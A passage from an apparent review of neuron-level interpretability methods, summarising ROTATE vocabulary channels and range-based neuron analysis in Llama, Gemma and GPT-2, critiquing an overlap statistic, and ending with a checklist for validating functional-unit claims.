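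Avrahamy and colleagues try to split each neuron into several parts. Their method, ROTATE, starts from one of a neuron's weight vectors and searches for nearby directions whose effects on the vocabulary have high kurtosis. Each time it finds one, it masks the tokens responsible and searches again. They call these directions vocabulary channels. To test a channel, they had a language model describe it, then write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that didn't, and checked whether the neuron was more active on the texts that fit.

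They did this for 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, so striking examples couldn't dominate. The descriptions passed 58% to 71% of the time in Llama and 46% to 47% in Gemma, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Descriptions based on sparse autoencoders passed 33% to 49% of the time. A neuron's weights evidently reveal a good deal about when it will be active, but many descriptions still fail.

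In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) instead divide a unit's activations into ranges by size. Their "neurons" are dimensions of the residual stream. They ranked GPT-2's dimensions by how strongly they activate for each class of text and compared the top 30% for positive and negative film reviews. The two groups shared more than 60% of their dimensions. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues conclude that most of these dimensions represent several concepts. But two random groups of that size would share about 30%, and an outlier dimension that is large on every token would rank near the top for both classes whether or not it represents anything about reviews.

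Their intervention is more persuasive. For each concept, they found the range that holds most of a dimension's values and altered the dimension only when its value was in that range. Compared with masking the whole dimension, this reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, and by up to 14 in Llama-3.2-3B. So ablating a whole unit can also destroy functions unrelated to the one under study.

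### Tests for a new class

These problems suggest what researchers should do before they claim that a statistic identifies units with a particular function:

1. Fix the selection rule before examining what the units do, report how the results change with the cutoff, and use a rule that can return no units at all.
2. Apply the rule unchanged to models that played no part in designing it, including other training runs of the same architecture and at least one other model family.
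3. Test every selected unit or a random sample of them, and report the whole spread of effects along with the best examples.
4. Compare the units with others from the same layer that fire about as often and move the residual stream about as far when ablated.
5. Ablate on ordinary text that the selection didn't use, one unit at a time and all together, with more than one replacement value.
6. Block the proposed mechanism and check that the effect shrinks, as the frozen-normalization experiment did for entropy neurons.
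7. Report how many of the selected units have the function, and search the unselected ones to estimate how many the rule misses.
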